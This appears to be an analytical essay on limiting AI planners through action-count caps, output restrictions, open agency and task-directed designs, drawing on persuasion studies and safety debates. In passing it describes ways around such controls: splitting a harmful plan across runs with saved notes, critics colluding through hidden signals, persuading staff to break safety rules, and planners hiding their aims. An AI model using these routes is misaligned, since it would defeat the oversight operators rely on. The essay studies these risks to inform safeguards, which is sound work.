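Osogami proposes a rule for agents whose surroundings are too complex to model. Once there is enough evidence that every sequence of $T-1$ actions carries very low risk, the agent may take up to $T$ actions in a row unsupervised. It must then stop or continue under supervision. Developers would have to give a regulator a list of permitted actions, the proposed limit and the evidence for shorter sequences. When several agents work together, the limit would apply to the combined graph of their actions, so that they couldn't evade it by dividing up a task.

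The rule assumes that one more action adds only a little risk. Anand and colleagues' system is a counterexample because only one sequence of three commands makes it unsafe. Counting failures among shorter sequences would give no warning, but measuring how close the system came to failure would.

The starting state is another difficulty. Osogami wants action sequences to be acceptable from any state that would normally occur without the agent. But if the agent takes all the actions it is allowed, stops and starts again, the second run begins in a world the first run changed. A planner could spread a harmful plan over many short runs, using saved notes to keep track of it.

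The limit also depends on what counts as one action. Osogami suggests counting tool calls and physical interactions but not each word a model generates. A call that runs a thousand-line program would then count once. He leaves open how to make agents stop reliably, but suggests building the limit into the agent's objective. A counter in the harness would be safer because it would work whatever the planner's objective.

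Despite these problems, the rule would limit how much an agent can do before a person looks at its work. It would also slow the spread of autonomous agents, as Osogami intends.

### When the planner's output is words

Suppose engineers remove every skill except one that displays text. The planner can no longer move anything, but people can still act on what they read. The skill's certificate may state that it displays text correctly and only to permitted readers. If a reader does something harmful on the planner's advice, this is misuse, because the specification didn't cover how the text affects people.

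Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, measured some of these effects in 18,978 conversations. Participants rated a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI system, and rated it again. Elite debaters, including four world champions, shifted ratings by 8.3 points more than a chat about a neutral topic did. The AI systems shifted ratings by 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

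Without limits on the interface, the AI systems wrote about 294 words per message and replied in under a second. The team also tested them at the debaters' typical pace, about 50 words per message and 90 seconds per reply, which reduced their effect by roughly 30%. They were then no more persuasive than debaters who had received extra coaching, but they still moved ratings by nearly 10 points. Limiting the length and speed of messages therefore reduces the planner's influence, but leaves it as persuasive as a very skilled person.

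In another experiment, words also changed what people did. Participants could donate part of a £1 bonus to charity. Compared with a neutral chat, professional canvassers raised the average donation by about 7 pence and the AI system by about 21 pence. Designers also can't rely on readers to reject false claims. In the political conversations, how much participants thought their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how many of its claims were inaccurate.

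Persuasion has a much smaller effect when it has to stay hidden in ordinary use. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave 3,160 people a chatbot for everyday tasks. For one group, the chatbot argued against each user's view on universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. After eight weeks, support had shifted by about 1 percentage point, too little to distinguish from chance, although a broader measure of attitudes showed a small effect. A single openly persuasive conversation shifted support by 21 points. The subject rarely came up naturally, and 40% of the covert group never had a conversation that mentioned the policy.

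Persuasion also fades. When Hackenburg and colleagues asked participants about the same political statements 5 to 10 months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. This is reassuring for elections, but less so when an AI needs a nurse to open a drug cabinet just once.

Neither team tested whether an AI system can talk trained staff into breaking a safety rule, so a hospital can't use these figures to estimate how likely that is. But a worst-case guarantee must hold for the most persuadable person with the necessary authority, not just the average person. If each of ten administrators independently had a 5% chance of giving in, the chance of at least one giving in would be about 40%.

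Text can cause harm without making anyone believe something false. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the essayist Gwern gives the example of navigation apps, which only recommend routes. So many drivers follow these recommendations that the apps change the traffic, and if each driver takes the route that looks fastest, everyone may arrive later.

Some written outputs are easier to make safe. If a planner produces only formal proofs, and people see only which lemmas the checker has accepted, the planner has almost no opportunity to persuade them. A hospital could similarly let a planner propose staff timetables and have a simple program check that every ward has enough nurses. This kind of check doesn't work for a recommendation to operate on a patient, because no program can check whether the advice is right.

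### Dividing the planner as well

Eric Drexler, a researcher at Oxford, proposes splitting up the planning as well as the action. In his "open agency", several AI models propose plans, and other models criticise and compare them to help people choose. Separate agents then carry out the chosen plan in small steps, each with a fixed budget and deadline, while other systems monitor the results. A hospital reorganising its deliveries could collect several plans this way and try the best one on a single ward for a week.

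Drexler does not require any of these models to be weak, writing that "division of labor does not imply division of competence". Safety is supposed to come from each model's limited role and from independent checks on its work. The arrangement can therefore handle tasks for which nobody could write a certificate, but it gives no worst-case guarantee.

Much depends on whether the checks are independent. Suppose each of three critics misses 10% of dangerous plans. If their misses are independent, 0.1% of dangerous plans get past all three. If the critics are copies of one model and miss the same plans, 10% get through. Capable models might also cooperate, for example by hiding signals to each other in the plans. Drexler acknowledges that dangerous agents would remain a threat, and that preventing them may require human coordination that is hard to achieve.

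### Pressure to widen the interface

Gwern argues that AI systems that only give advice, which he calls tools, will lose out to agents that act, partly because waiting for human approval is slow. Suppose a planner takes 10 seconds to decide and a person takes 30 seconds to approve the decision. Removing the person makes the process four times as fast. If a better planner needs only 1 second, removing the person makes it 31 times as fast. The temptation to remove the check therefore grows as the planner improves.

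The other reason is that acting helps a system learn, because it can choose which data to collect and which experiments to run. An agent can also decide not to act, so with enough experience it should do at least as well as a tool at any task. Gwern cites chess played by teams of people and computers. People contributed a great deal at first, but as the programs improved, human mistakes increasingly decided the games.

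This comparison measures only task performance and leaves out the harm from accidents. A narrow interface can remain in use where regulators or insurers make operators take accidents into account. Airbus has sold airliners with hard flight limits for decades, in competition with aircraft whose pilots can override such limits. Gwern accepts that regulation and fear of disasters may slow or stop the adoption of agents, but expects the pressure to adopt them to remain.

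His argument gives a reason to expect that owners won't leave the interface fixed, but it doesn't show that a fixed interface is unsafe. Many owners will add skills, raise limits and drop approvals, and each change can invalidate a premise that was true when engineers certified the system. Some language models already write their own skills, which widens the interface.

### Whether the planner's aims must be right anyway

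Some researchers doubt that any limit can replace the right aims. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* describes an advanced AI system that carries out limited orders instead of pursuing long-term goals of its own. Such a system can ask questions as it works and needs only enough power for the task. But it still has to identify what the user wants, avoid serious side effects and produce plans that people can verify, which Arbital lists as unsolved problems.

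Two AI safety researchers, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, disagree on that page about how much the limits help. Yudkowsky thinks it more likely than not that a system with limited tasks would be much easier to make safe than one that decides for itself what is good for the world. Christiano expects the limits to add little safety and impose a heavy burden, because people would have to take part in every medium- or long-term decision. He would rather have the system predict the instruction a person would give, act on that prediction and ask the person only occasionally. He expects most wrong predictions to be harmless as long as the system is trying to do what people want.

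Yudkowsky objects that a powerful search for plans people would approve could find one that they would approve by mistake and that would kill them. Hackenburg and colleagues' results lend this worry some support, since their participants were poor at noticing false claims. The worry applies equally to a planner behind a fixed interface if a person has to approve its plans.

Where the planner's words can do serious harm, safety has to come partly from the planner's aims as well as the interface. Engineers might shape those aims with penalties or with something like Byrnes's steering subsystem, but they can't reliably confirm the aims of a planner that has reason to hide them. A narrow interface is still worth having because it reduces the harm that a planner with bad aims can do.

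### Disagreements about facts and about tasks

Several of these disputes are about facts, and evidence could settle them.

| Question | Evidence that would help |
|---|---|
| Can a far more capable planner get around a small filter with a machine-checked proof? | attacks by the strongest available models on complete systems, including the hardware |
| Do AI critics miss the same dangerous plans? | tests of several critics on plans with known faults |
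| Can an AI system talk trained staff into breaking a safety rule? | controlled trials in which staff face realistic requests that can do no harm |
| Does competition widen interfaces? | records of how limits change over time, with and without regulation |

Other disputes arise because people have different tasks in mind, and each side can be right about its own. Designers can list the relevant harms and calculate stopping distances for a robot's wheels, so all four premises may well hold there. They can do neither for an AI system that advises a government. Drexler similarly says that single agents may be unproblematic for narrow tasks such as driving a car, and recommends open agencies for projects such as building a factory or developing a drug.

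The hospital robot's braking filter can prevent collisions whatever its planner commands, as long as the filter's assumptions hold. But if the planner also advises doctors through the robot's screen, the filter does nothing to make that advice safe.
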